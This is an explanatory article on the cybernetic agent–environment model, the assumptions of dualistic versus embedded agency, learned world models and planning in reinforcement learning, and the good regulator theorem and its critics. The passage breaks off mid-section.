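# The cybernetic model of agency and the assumption that an agent is outside and larger than its environment

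## The agent and environment loop

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, the cybernetic agent model mathematically describes a decision-maker, called the agent, and its surroundings, called the environment, as two systems that take turns exchanging signals. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and usually a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Almost all work in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error to collect reward, uses this model, as do several theories of ideal rational agents. Much of that work also assumes that the agent is outside its environment and large enough to hold a complete model of it.

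A program that plays the board game Go fits both assumptions fairly well. The board has 361 points, each of them empty, black or white, and the rules fit on a page. The program sends a move and gets the opponent's reply. It can keep an exact copy of the position in memory and try out moves on the copy before it plays one. No arrangement of stones can cut the computer's power or overwrite its memory.

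A robot that fetches boxes in a warehouse also sends out actions (turn the wheels, lift the arm) and gets back observations (camera images, the weight on the arm), but its computer, battery and memory are inside the warehouse with the shelves and forklifts. A complete model of the warehouse would have to include the robot, and therefore the memory that stores the model. Planning drains the battery, and the forklifts keep moving while the robot plans. A falling box can break the processor. Researchers describe the robot and the Go program with the same mathematics, which raises the question of how much of what they have proved about agents like the program also holds for agents like the robot.

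### Hutter's definition

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter set out the "cybernetic or agent model" in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and stated it as a formal definition in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007). The agent and the environment interact in cycles $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$. In cycle $k$, the agent produces an action $y_k$. A rule called the policy, $p$, determines this action from the history of all earlier actions and percepts, $y_1x_1 \ldots y_{k-1}x_{k-1}$. The environment then produces a percept $x_k$, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$ and depends on the history and the new action. If the environment is deterministic, a function $q$ determines the percept. Otherwise, a probability distribution $\mu$ gives the chance of each possible percept.

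The Go program's observation is the board after the opponent's reply, so the opponent is part of the environment. *An Information Theoretic Representation of Agent Dynamics as Set Intersections* (2011) treats chess the same way, with one player, Peter, as the agent and the other, Magnus, as the environment. The reward could be 1 at the end of a won game and 0 after every earlier move. The robot might get a reward of 1 for each box it delivers.

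Hutter points out that the definitions of agent and environment mirror each other, apart from the reward. Each is a rule that turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. He breaks the symmetry on purpose because, he writes, humans will eventually be the environment, and they want to dictate to the agent what is good, not the other way round.

The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. If policy $p$ meets a deterministic environment $q$ for $m$ cycles, the total is $V^{pq}_{1m} = r_1 + \ldots + r_m$. When several environments are possible, the value of the policy is the average of these totals, in which each environment counts in proportion to its probability:

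$$V^{p}_{\mu} = \sum_{q} \mu(q)\, V^{pq}_{1m}$$

A policy that would collect 10 units of reward in an environment of probability 0.7, and 2 in an environment of probability 0.3, has value 7.6. Hutter allows the probabilities to represent either real chance in the environment or ignorance about which deterministic environment is the true one.

The sum includes rewards beyond the next cycle because an agent that ignored them could act badly. In Hutter's example, a series of chess games in which only a win earns reward, an agent that looked one cycle ahead would play very badly. It would still play badly if the reward tracked the pieces on the board. Hutter keeps the lifetime $m$ finite, partly because an endless sum of rewards may have no limit. A more common remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1. Later rewards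 count for less, and the sum stays finite as long as the rewards are bounded. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now.

### Two machines with private memory

Hutter also draws the model as a pair of Turing machines. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's mathematical idealisation of a computer. It has a finite set of internal states and a tape of cells, each of which holds a symbol or a blank. At every step, a fixed rule uses the current state and the symbol under the machine's head to determine the next state, the symbol to write, and whether the head stays put or moves one cell left or right. The machine stops when it enters its halt state. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) gives the formal definition. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine by treating the contents of a tape as a program, as Bill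 Hibbard explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

Hutter models the agent's policy as one machine, $p$, and the environment as another, $q$. They share two tapes. In cycle $k$, $p$ writes the action $y_k$ on one tape and $q$ reads it. Then $q$ writes the reward and the observation on the other tape, and $p$ reads them. A reading head must always stay behind the writing head, so neither machine can react to a signal before the other has sent it. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, and Hutter calls these tapes "mutually inaccessible".

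That last condition separates the agent from its environment. Because $q$ cannot read $p$'s work tape, the environment gets information about the agent's deliberations only through the agent's actions. Because $q$ cannot write there, nothing in the environment can damage the agent's memory or alter its policy. The worst the environment can do is send bad percepts. The agent's calculations do not in themselves affect the environment either. The next percept waits until $y_k$ is on the tape, so the agent loses nothing by computing for a million steps instead of one. None of this is true of the warehouse robot. A technician can read its memory, water can ruin it, and each second of calculation uses up charge and time.

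The condition stops $q$ from reading the other machine's work tape, but $q$ can still contain the same program as $p$. Such an environment could predict the agent's next action by computing it before the agent writes it down, even though the two are entirely separate by Hutter's definition.

### Where the loop comes from

Cybernetics is the study of feedback, in which the effects of a system's actions come back to it as inputs. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow (1943), is one of its founding papers. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback, in which a system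 acts to shrink the gap between the present state and a goal, as a torpedo does when it steers towards its target.

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin with an object "relatively abstracted from its surroundings for study". They define output as any change that the object produces in its surroundings, and input as any outside event that modifies the object "in any manner". This is much broader than Hutter's model, where the only inputs are symbols on a tape. If a box falls on the robot and cracks its processor, that is an input in the 1943 sense but not a percept in Hutter's model.

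The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby was more relaxed still about the boundary. In *Design for a Brain* (1952) he treats an organism and its environment as one system and describes the line between them as "partly conceptual" and to that extent arbitrary. If a mechanic with an artificial arm is repairing an engine, one may count the arm as part of the mechanic or as part of the machinery that he is struggling with. Even the bones in a sculptor's arm can count as the environment of the sculptor's nervous system. (Ashby later worked on what such a system needs to know: in 1970 Conant and Ashby published a theorem that the best and simplest regulator of a system must be a model of that system.)

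Control theory, the engineering of systems such as autopilots, has the same loop under other names. Shane Legg and Hutter note in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that their agent corresponds to the controller, and their environment to the "plant" that it controls. The rewards and values come from sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing a series of actions when each one affects what happens next. Hutter describes his account of agents in known environments as the essence of that theory in a new form.

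Sutton and Barto keep some of Ashby's flexibility in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. They warn that a reinforcement learning agent is not like a whole robot, which may contain many agents and other components. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they place the boundary between agent and environment at "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". A robot's battery and wheels therefore belong to the environment, because the agent cannot set their condition at will. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the agent just as narrowly, as the decision-maker, and the environment as everything else.

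Drawing the boundary this way solves part of the problem in the warehouse, because a plan can treat the battery's charge as one more variable, like the position of a box. The rest of the problem remains because some piece of hardware has to compute the policy, and that hardware is still in the warehouse however far inwards one moves the boundary.

### States and beliefs

Most work in reinforcement learning uses states instead of Hutter's long histories. A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a probability $P(s' \mid a, s)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) traces the formalism to dynamic programming, a family of methods that solve a long decision problem by breaking it into smaller ones. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present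 state and action. The stones on a Go board almost have this property, but the ko rule forbids a move that would restore the previous position, so a complete state must also record any move the rule currently forbids.

In a partially observable MDP, the agent gets an observation $o$ with probability $P(o \mid s)$ instead of seeing the state $s$ itself, and has to infer whatever the observation leaves out. The robot's camera shows one aisle, but what happens next may depend on a forklift in another. Hutter's model needs no changes to cover this case, because *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* treats the whole history as the state and assumes neither the Markov property nor full access to the environment. The drawback is that no state occurs twice in the agent's lifetime.

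Inference of this kind normally uses Bayes' rule. The agent starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before the evidence comes in. After it observes some evidence $e$, it moves to a posterior:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses about an aisle. Either it is quiet and blocked on 10% of trips, or it is busy and blocked on 60%. The prior is 0.8 for quiet and 0.2 for busy. The aisle is blocked on the first trip. Multiplying each prior by the chance of a blockage under that hypothesis gives 0.08 for quiet and 0.12 for busy, and dividing by their sum gives posteriors of 0.4 and 0.6, so "busy" is now the more likely hypothesis. If the robot had given "busy" a prior of zero, no number of blocked trips would have raised its probability, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero.

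The hypotheses can also be entire environments. The agent then begins with a large collection of possible functions $q$, gives each a prior, and drops those that conflict with what it observes. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI does this with every computable environment, which no real computer could do.

### Outside and larger

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call agents of this idealised sort "dualistic". Such agents exist outside their environment, interact with it only in set ways, and have to be larger than it. The contrast is with embedded agents, which are part of the environment that they act on. (Hutter too writes of an agent "embedded" in an unknown environment, but he means only that the two exchange signals.)

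An agent is outside its environment if the two affect each other only through actions and percepts. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) lists this sharp distinction between agent and environment as the first strong assumption of the agent–environment model, and objects that real intelligent agents do not appear ready-made. An agent is larger than its environment if it has the memory and computing power for a complete model of the environment, or of every environment it considers possible.

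Hutter defines the agent and environment as two separate machines, but does not restrict their sizes. The policy $p$ could be a thermostat with two settings, and the environment $q$ could be a simulation of a whole city. This agent would be outside its environment but far smaller than it. Size starts to matter when an agent has to plan with a complete model of its environment, which the thermostat does not need to do.

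It seems impossible for an agent to be inside its environment and physically larger than it. Demski and Garrabrant infer from this that an embedded agent cannot store an accurate and detailed model of its environment. An agent like the warehouse robot therefore violates both assumptions, but solving the problems caused by one violation need not solve those caused by the other. More memory or a coarser map might make up for the robot's limited storage, but neither would keep a forklift from crushing the memory or stop the robot's planning from draining the battery.

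## What a world model is and how an agent plans with it

A floor plan shows the warehouse robot where the shelves are. To choose a route, the robot also needs to predict what will happen if it takes one, and a world model makes these predictions. In a Markov decision process, a world model consists of an estimate $\hat{P}(s' \mid a, s)$ of the true transition probabilities and usually an estimate $\hat{r}(s, a)$ of the reward. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any estimate of the transition probabilities with error within some bound $\epsilon$, and proves under this definition that sufficiently general agents must have one.

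Other papers use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) applies it to any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on the term. It proposes defining a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions, built with finite computing resources, so a world model in this sense is always an approximation.

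A Go program's world model consists of the rules and some guess at how the opponent plays. The program needs both to work out where the stones will be after a particular move and the opponent's reply. It also has a policy, which maps a position to a move, a value function, which maps a position to the total reward the program can expect from there, and a copy of the board, which represents the present state. These are easy to confuse with a world model, but none of them is enough to predict where the stones will be. Some research on language models uses "world model" for a representation of the present state alone, a usage that Richens and colleagues explicitly exclude.

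### Learning with and without a model

Model-based reinforcement learning builds or learns a model of the environment and uses it to choose actions. Model-free reinforcement learning learns a policy or a value function directly from experience. After a few hundred deliveries, a model-free robot might have learned that one corridor yields an average reward of 9.6 and another yields 9, but it would have no record of why. If the warehouse manager moved the delivery point, the robot would have to drive both routes many more times to correct its averages. A model-based robot could change the location in its model and recalculate without driving either route.

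As *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, an agent that predicts its environment perfectly does not need to interact with it to find the best policy. In practice the agent's model contains errors, and these lead to errors in its plans. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) observed that model-free methods had long led on Atari video games, where the screen is complicated and the agent isn't given the rules, but did far worse than planners at chess and Go, which reward precise lookahead.

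### From experience to a plan

A model-based agent first collects experience, recording each step as a state, an action, the reward and the next state. It then fits the model to these records by supervised learning. Predicting the reward is a regression problem, and predicting the next state means estimating a probability distribution. For the warehouse robot, fitting could be as simple as counting how often a corridor was clear.

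To plan, the agent starts from its present state and feeds a candidate action into the model. The model predicts the next state, which the agent feeds back in with the next candidate action, and so on. This chain of predictions is called a rollout. The agent scores each rollout, for example by adding up the predicted rewards, and picks the best. Usually it carries out only the first action, observes what happened, and plans again from there. Engineers call this model predictive control. The agent also adds the new observations to its store of experience and refits the model from time to time.

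When there are few enough states, the agent can skip the rollouts and solve for the values directly. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, relates the value of a state under the best policy to the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \Big[\, r(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid a, s)\, V(s') \Big]$$

Each action's total is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the average value of the possible next states. The value of $s$ is the largest of these totals. An agent that does not know $r$ and $P$ uses its estimates $\hat{r}$ and $\hat{P}$ instead.

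Suppose the robot stands at a junction with a box whose delivery earns 10, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The short corridor takes one step and the long corridor takes two, so the long one is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. If the short corridor is clear, the robot gets the full 10. If something blocks it, the robot uses up a step finding out, turns back and takes the long corridor after all, which is worth $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. With a probability $p$ that the short corridor is clear, trying it is worth

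$$10p + 8.1(1 - p) = 8.1 + 1.9p$$

At $p = 0.8$ this comes to 9.62, so the robot should take the short corridor. The two routes are equally good when $8.1 + 1.9p = 9$, which gives a $p$ of about 0.47. Below that, the robot should take the long corridor.

The robot has to estimate $p$. With the earlier prior of 0.8 for a quiet aisle (clear on 90% of trips) and 0.2 for a busy one (clear on 40%), its first estimate is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. One blocked trip lowers the estimate to 0.6, which makes the short corridor worth 9.24, still the better choice. A second blocked trip lowers the estimate to 0.45 and the short corridor's estimated value to 8.96, so the robot switches to the long one.

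If the aisle is actually quiet and the robot was just unlucky twice, this plan is wrong. The short corridor is worth 9.81, so the robot loses 0.81 on every trip. Because it no longer drives down the short corridor, it also stops collecting the evidence that would correct its estimate. This is why reinforcement learners need some exploration, which means occasionally trying an action that looks worse. The opposite mistake does less harm. If the aisle is busy but the robot still believes that $p$ is 0.8, it loses only 0.14 a trip, and every trip gives it another chance to correct its estimate. Many errors do no harm. For example, an estimate of 0.6 leads to the same choice as the true value of 0.9, because both are above 0.47.

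### Errors that compound

The corridor plan looks only two or three steps ahead. Over longer rollouts, errors build up because each prediction becomes the input to the next. If a model predicts 99% of single steps correctly and its errors are independent, the chance that a 50-step rollout contains no error is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. At 95% accuracy per step, the chance is under 8%.

When states are quantities such as positions and speeds, the size of the model's error matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound on it, which it credits to Asadi and colleagues. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error the model makes in one step, and let $L$ be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. Small differences between states can grow when $L$ is above 1, as with a marble balanced on a ridge, and they shrink when $L$ is below 1, as with a marble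 settling into a bowl. An error of size $e$ can grow to at most $Le + \epsilon$ after another step. After $H$ steps the total is at most $\epsilon(1 + L + \ldots + L^{H-1})$, which for $L$ above 1 grows roughly like $\epsilon L^H/(L-1)$. With $L = 1.1$, fifty steps can magnify a one-step error more than a thousandfold. With $L = 0.9$, the total never reaches ten times the one-step error, however long the rollout.

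Measured errors vary as widely as the bound suggests. *SmallWorlds* (2025) tracked the errors of several world models as rollouts got longer. One model, MoSim, did well over short stretches, but its error then grew exponentially, perhaps because it computes each state from the previous one alone. The errors of the other three grew much less. On a task with a spinning object, the error even fell over time, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict. Models that predict in words can also carry errors forward. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) planted a made-up fact in a model's description of the current state. The false fact persisted when the model fed its own predictions back in step by step, but its effect faded when the model reasoned its way to the later state without re-entering predicted states.

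Planning can make model errors worse, because the planner searches for whatever the model scores highest. Suppose the robot chooses among a hundred routes that are all worth 9, and its estimates are off by up to 0.5 in either direction. It will pick a route that it rates at nearly 9.5 but that is worth only 9. The more routes it compares, the more likely it is to choose one because of an error in the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this model exploitation. Common defences are to keep rollouts short and to train several models on the same data, since disagreement among them suggests that a prediction is unreliable. Replanning after each action also helps, because every real observation replaces a predicted one.

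Another remedy is to train the model on its own predictions. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, tried this with a family of robot world models built at Meta. The task was to move a simulated arm around a large kitchen appliance to a target on the other side. Models trained on two-step rollouts, in which each prediction is fed back in to make the next, gave erratic results, and one with 300 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) did better than one with a billion. The team then repeated the last phase of training with ten-step rollouts. Performance now improved steadily with the amount of computation used in training, and prediction errors fell. This training also used sharper images, so the longer rollouts may not account for all of the improvement.

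### Models that keep only what matters for value

The corridor model leaves out the colour of the floor, the labels on the shelves and nearly everything else in the warehouse, but it can still give the right plan because none of these affects the reward. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) makes this idea exact. A Bellman update takes a guess at the values of all states and improves it by computing the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, using either the best action or the action that a given policy would choose. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of guesses if they produce the same updates. An agent with limited memory can use the simplest of the equivalent models.

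Such a model can be false as a description. Suppose the robot's model predicts that the short corridor always leads to the delivery point and always yields 9.62. No trip yields 9.62, but at $p = 0.8$ the model gives the junction the right value. That value can be wrong for guesses outside the "given set of guesses". If roadworks lengthen the long corridor so that it is worth only 8, the detour after a blocked trip is worth less too, and the true value of trying the short corridor drops to 9.44, but the simplified model still gives 9.62. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) contrasts this approach with classical model learning, which does not take into account how the agent will use the model and may therefore use capacity on irrelevant details.

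MuZero, built by Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind in 2019, is the best-known agent with a model of this kind. One part of its neural network turns past observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Another part takes a hidden state and a candidate action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The network also predicts a policy and a value from each hidden state. Training adjusts all the parts together to make their predictions match the rewards that followed, the moves its search rated highest, and the eventual results. A hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the board. MuZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and mostly explores the promising branches. It ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

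MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program, at Go, chess and shogi, although only AlphaZero had been given the rules. It also beat R2D2, the best model-free agent of the time, in 42 of 57 Atari games. Schrittwieser and colleagues then tested MuZero with longer searches. In Go, its learned model worked as well as AlphaZero's perfect one in searches of up to ten seconds, although training had used searches of about a tenth of a second. In Atari, the gains from longer searches were small and levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

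A model that predicts its own hidden states can also keep too little information. In Zhu's extreme case, the encoder, the part of a network that turns observations into hidden states, produces the same hidden state whatever the agent sees. The model then predicts the next hidden state perfectly, but the agent learns nothing it can use. Zhu calls a hidden state "control sufficient" if an agent that sees only this state can do as well as one that remembers its whole history.

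### Learned world models in 2025 and 2026

An agent can search with its model every time it has to act, as MuZero does, or it can use the model beforehand to train a policy. The second method goes back to Dyna, which Richard Sutton described in 1990 and 1991. A Dyna agent acted, learned a model and planned in one loop, and it could learn from experience generated by the model as well as from real experience. The first Dreamer agent, in 2019, applied the idea to images by compressing them into hidden states and training its policy on sequences of those states that its model predicted. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced a later version, which was the first algorithm to learn to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples.

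That version learned by playing the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) removed this step because a half-trained policy can do damage if it controls a physical robot. Their agent, Dreamer 4, first learned a world model from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It then learned to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally improved its policy by trial and error inside the model. In 1,000 one-hour test games, it found a diamond in 0.7% and made an iron pickaxe, an earlier milestone, in 29%. An imitation learner built on Google's Gemma 3 model made the pickaxe in 11%.

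Most of what Dreamer 4's model learned came from video alone. When Hafner and colleagues gave it the players' keyboard and mouse actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as with all of them. A person playing inside the model, as if it were the game, completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. However, the model could take into account only the last 9.6 seconds, while experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. Items in the player's inventory also sometimes changed for no reason.

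Recent robot systems search for a movement each time they act. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the planner controls an arm with a model trained on less than 62 hours of video of robots of the same type. The user supplies a photograph of the goal. An encoder turns it and the current camera image into arrays of numbers, and the model predicts how the current array will change after a given movement. The planner samples 800 candidate movements at random and scores each by the distance between the predicted array and the goal array. It then shifts its sampling towards the best candidates and repeats the process. After ten rounds, the arm makes the chosen movement and the planner starts again.

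This took 16 seconds per movement, compared with four minutes for a planner that used a video-generating model. Across two laboratories, the arm grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It picked up and placed the cup in 80%, but for this task the experimenters also supplied photographs of two intermediate stages. According to *V-JEPA 2*, planning further ahead is hard because errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

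The RoboJEPA models use the same kind of planner with a single goal image and no intermediate stages. Zholus and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 types of robot. On a real arm, the largest succeeded in 67% of grasping trials, 50% of lifting trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials. A rival system without an explicit world model, $\pi_{0.5}$, did better at pick-and-place (53%) but failed every lifting trial. It received its goals as written instructions, so the comparison is loose. Zholus and colleagues also forecast the prediction errors of their two largest models fairly accurately from a curve fitted to the errors of smaller ones. The curve suggests that more computation on the same data would bring little further improvement.

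Other groups have begun to merge the world model with the policy. In *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), a single network proposes an action, generates a picture of the likely result, and uses the picture to decide whether to continue or revise its plan. Zhu describes a range of such "world-action models". One of them, Fast-WAM, learns to predict both actions and future video, but it can skip the video when it acts and still perform about as well as systems that generate it. A world model may therefore help partly because of what the network learns while training to predict, even if the agent never uses the model to plan.

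### The action as a free input

All the planners described here treat the action as a free input to the model. The search that RoboJEPA's planner carries out at time $t$ can be written as

$$a^{*}_{t:t+H-1} = \arg\min_{a_{t:t+H-1}} \big\| \hat{z}_{t+H}(a_{t:t+H-1}) - z_g \big\|_1$$

Here $z_g$ is the encoded goal image, and $\hat{z}_{t+H}$ is the model's prediction for $H$ steps ahead if the robot carries out the actions $a_t$ to $a_{t+H-1}$. The planner can insert any action sequence, and the model will predict the result, even if the robot would never choose that sequence. Similarly, the corridor model contains a probability that the short corridor is clear, but no probability that the robot will take it. A world-action model also predicts actions, but when it predicts the result of a proposed action, it takes that action as given.

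The model also omits the hardware that does the planning. The robot's body can appear in the model, because RoboJEPA's cameras film the arm and the arm's state is one of the model's inputs. But the search runs on a cluster of graphics processors connected to the robot, and the model has no variable for the cluster, the contents of its memory or the several seconds that a search takes.

Hafner and colleagues deliberately built this separation into Dreamer 4's network. The part that handles the task and the policy can read the part that predicts the world, but the predicting part cannot read it. The agent can therefore affect the predictions only through its actions. If the predicting part had access to the task "find a diamond", it might learn to predict diamonds whatever the agent did. The predicting part is like Hutter's environment, which receives the agent's actions but cannot read its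 work tape. In the warehouse, the processor that compares 9.62 with 9 is on the same floor as the corridors, but the corridor model has no state in which a falling box has broken the processor.

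## Whether a capable agent must have a world model

Dreamer 4 and the RoboJEPA robots have world models because engineers built them in. A model-free robot has no part designed to predict the next state, yet it may deliver boxes just as well. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that agents don't need such a part. Richens and colleagues summarise his view as being that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from a loop of perception and action with no explicit representation of the world. A robot of this kind drives up to a corridor to see whether it is clear, instead of predicting it.

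Other researchers have tried to prove the opposite, that anything good enough at controlling its surroundings must contain a model of them. How much their theorems prove depends on how they define "good control" and "model".

### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that an engineer who models an airport's traffic before trying to control it is not wasting time. They describe regulation with five sets of events. Disturbances $D$, such as snow, affect a system $S$, which includes the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks. The regulator $R$, the control tower, responds. The system's state and the response together determine the outcome. $Z$ is the set of all possible outcomes, and $G$ is the subset of good ones.

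Success could mean that every outcome is in $G$, but for their theorem they define it as making the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\,\log p(z_k)$$

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes spread more evenly over more possibilities. Conant and Ashby chose it because it works even for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. However, entropy does not depend on whether the outcomes are good. In another of their examples, a hunter who always misses a passing pheasant is as successful by this measure as one who always hits it.

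Suppose a warehouse has two identical heaters and a cooler, and four kinds of weather are equally likely. The table shows the indoor temperature, in degrees Celsius, that each response produces.

| Weather | Heater A | Heater B | All off | Cooler | Simplest optimal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 18 | 18 | 14 | 10 | Heater A |
| Mild and dry | 22 | 22 | 18 | 14 | All off |
| Mild and humid | 22 | 22 | 18 | 14 | All off |
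| Hot | 26 | 26 | 22 | 18 | Cooler |

The regulator can keep the temperature at 18 every day, which gives an entropy of zero. Suppose instead that it runs a heater on only half of the cold days and otherwise leaves everything off. The temperature is then 18 on seven days out of eight and 14 on the other, and the entropy is about 0.54 bits. Running the heater on more of the cold days would lower the entropy.

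Conant and Ashby's lemma generalises this step. If a regulator's responses to one state of the system lead to two different outcomes, shifting some probability from one response to the other can always make the outcomes' probabilities more unequal. This lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to any given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome.

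An optimal regulator can toss a coin on cold days to choose between heater A and heater B, but always using heater A would give the same outcomes. If the regulator has only one response to each state, its response is a function of the state, $r = h(s)$. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator the simplest optimal regulator. They call it a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". They conclude that the brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment.

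Their theorem covers regulators that respond to an error as well as those that respond to its cause, but they consider responding to the cause better. A cow's brain responds to an error when the blood cools and it makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. It responds to the cause when nerves in the skin detect ice-cold air, and the cow's temperature then rises without falling first. A regulator that responds only to errors can't reduce the entropy of the outcome to zero, because each error is already part of the outcome.

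### A model that may contain nothing

The function $h$ is not a world model in the reinforcement learning sense. It specifies heater A for cold days, but it doesn't include the prediction that the cooler would bring the temperature down to 10, or any information about tomorrow's weather.

Such a model can also contain very little information about the present. The regulator responds to mild weather in the same way whether the air is dry or humid, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the humidity. With thick enough insulation, the building might stay at 18 degrees in all weather without any heating or cooling. The simplest optimal regulator would then be a constant function, and a heater that is never switched on would count as a model of the weather. Conant and Ashby say in their abstract that the regulator must be "isomorphic" with the system, which normally means a one-to-one match in structure,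 but they prove only that the regulator's behaviour is a function of the system's state. They also acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, and describe these as unnecessarily complex.

John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), says the paper that introduced the theorem has perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the theorem defines an internal model so broadly that the definition includes systems that use no internal model, and makes the same complaint about the related internal model principle in control theory. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem establishes that the regulator has a deterministic policy, which they do not consider meaningful evidence of a model.

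These objections undermine the claim in the theorem's title but not its proof. Wentworth also proposes a repaired version, in which any optimal minimal regulator must build an internal model because only a limited amount of information can reach its decision. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the original theorem to outcomes that can depend partly on chance.

### Beliefs in the eye of an observer

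Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use a different idea of a model in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They ask whether an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment that change as a reasonable person's beliefs would.

Suppose a forklift switches between two aisles at every step, and the warehouse robot must never be in the same aisle as the forklift. The robot's controller has no sensors and two internal states. The robot is in aisle 1 in state 1 and in aisle 2 in state 2, and the controller switches state at every step. If the robot and the forklift start in different aisles, they never meet.

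The controller is only a timer, but an observer can interpret state 1 as the belief that the forklift is in aisle 2, and state 2 as the belief that it is in aisle 1. These beliefs stay correct as the forklift moves, and they change as a person who knew the forklift's routine would expect.

To make this general, Virgo and colleagues begin with a "good set" of acceptable pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is the agent's state and $y$ is the environment's. They call the agent a good regulator if the good set contains at least one pair from which the combined system never leaves it. More exactly, there must be a non-empty set $K$ of acceptable pairs such that a system in $K$ always stays in $K$. The observer can then attribute to an agent in state $x$ the belief that the environment is in one of the states

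$$B(x) = \{\,y : (x, y) \in K\,\}$$

The belief is a set of possibilities without probabilities. Updating it means working out where each possibility could lead after the agent's action, then discarding the outcomes that conflict with the new sensor reading. The agent's next belief must include every remaining outcome and may include more, which corresponds to forgetting. Because the system never leaves $K$, the beliefs $B(x)$ always satisfy this rule. The converse of the theorem also holds, so an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it consistent beliefs under which it always meets its goal.

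Virgo and colleagues' proof applies to every good regulator in its setting, while Conant and Ashby's applies only to the simplest optimal ones. It holds whether the agent regulates its surroundings or its own body temperature, and the agent doesn't need to observe the whole environment. But the standard for good regulation is low. If the robot and the forklift start in the same aisle, they collide at every step, yet the controller still counts as a good regulator because it would have succeeded from a different start. The proof also assumes that nothing happens by chance, and Virgo and colleagues write that it is not obvious how to extend it to random systems.

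Much of the model comes from the observer, who chooses where the agent ends, what its goal is and which set $K$ to use, and these choices affect which beliefs the observer attributes to the agent. Virgo and colleagues accept that some of the resulting models are trivial. They give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so any belief attributed to it never changes and there is little point in taking it seriously. A detective who eliminates suspects as clues come in has beliefs that change with the evidence. Braitenberg vehicles, simple machines that steer by connecting their sensors to their motors, fall somewhere in between. Virgo and colleagues do not think their theorem obliges designers to build models, whereas Conant and Ashby thought theirs did.

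### Reading probabilities from choices

Richens and colleagues assume an agent with abilities well beyond those of a simple object such as a doorstop. They prove that a close estimate of the environment's true transition probabilities can be recovered from such an agent's behaviour.

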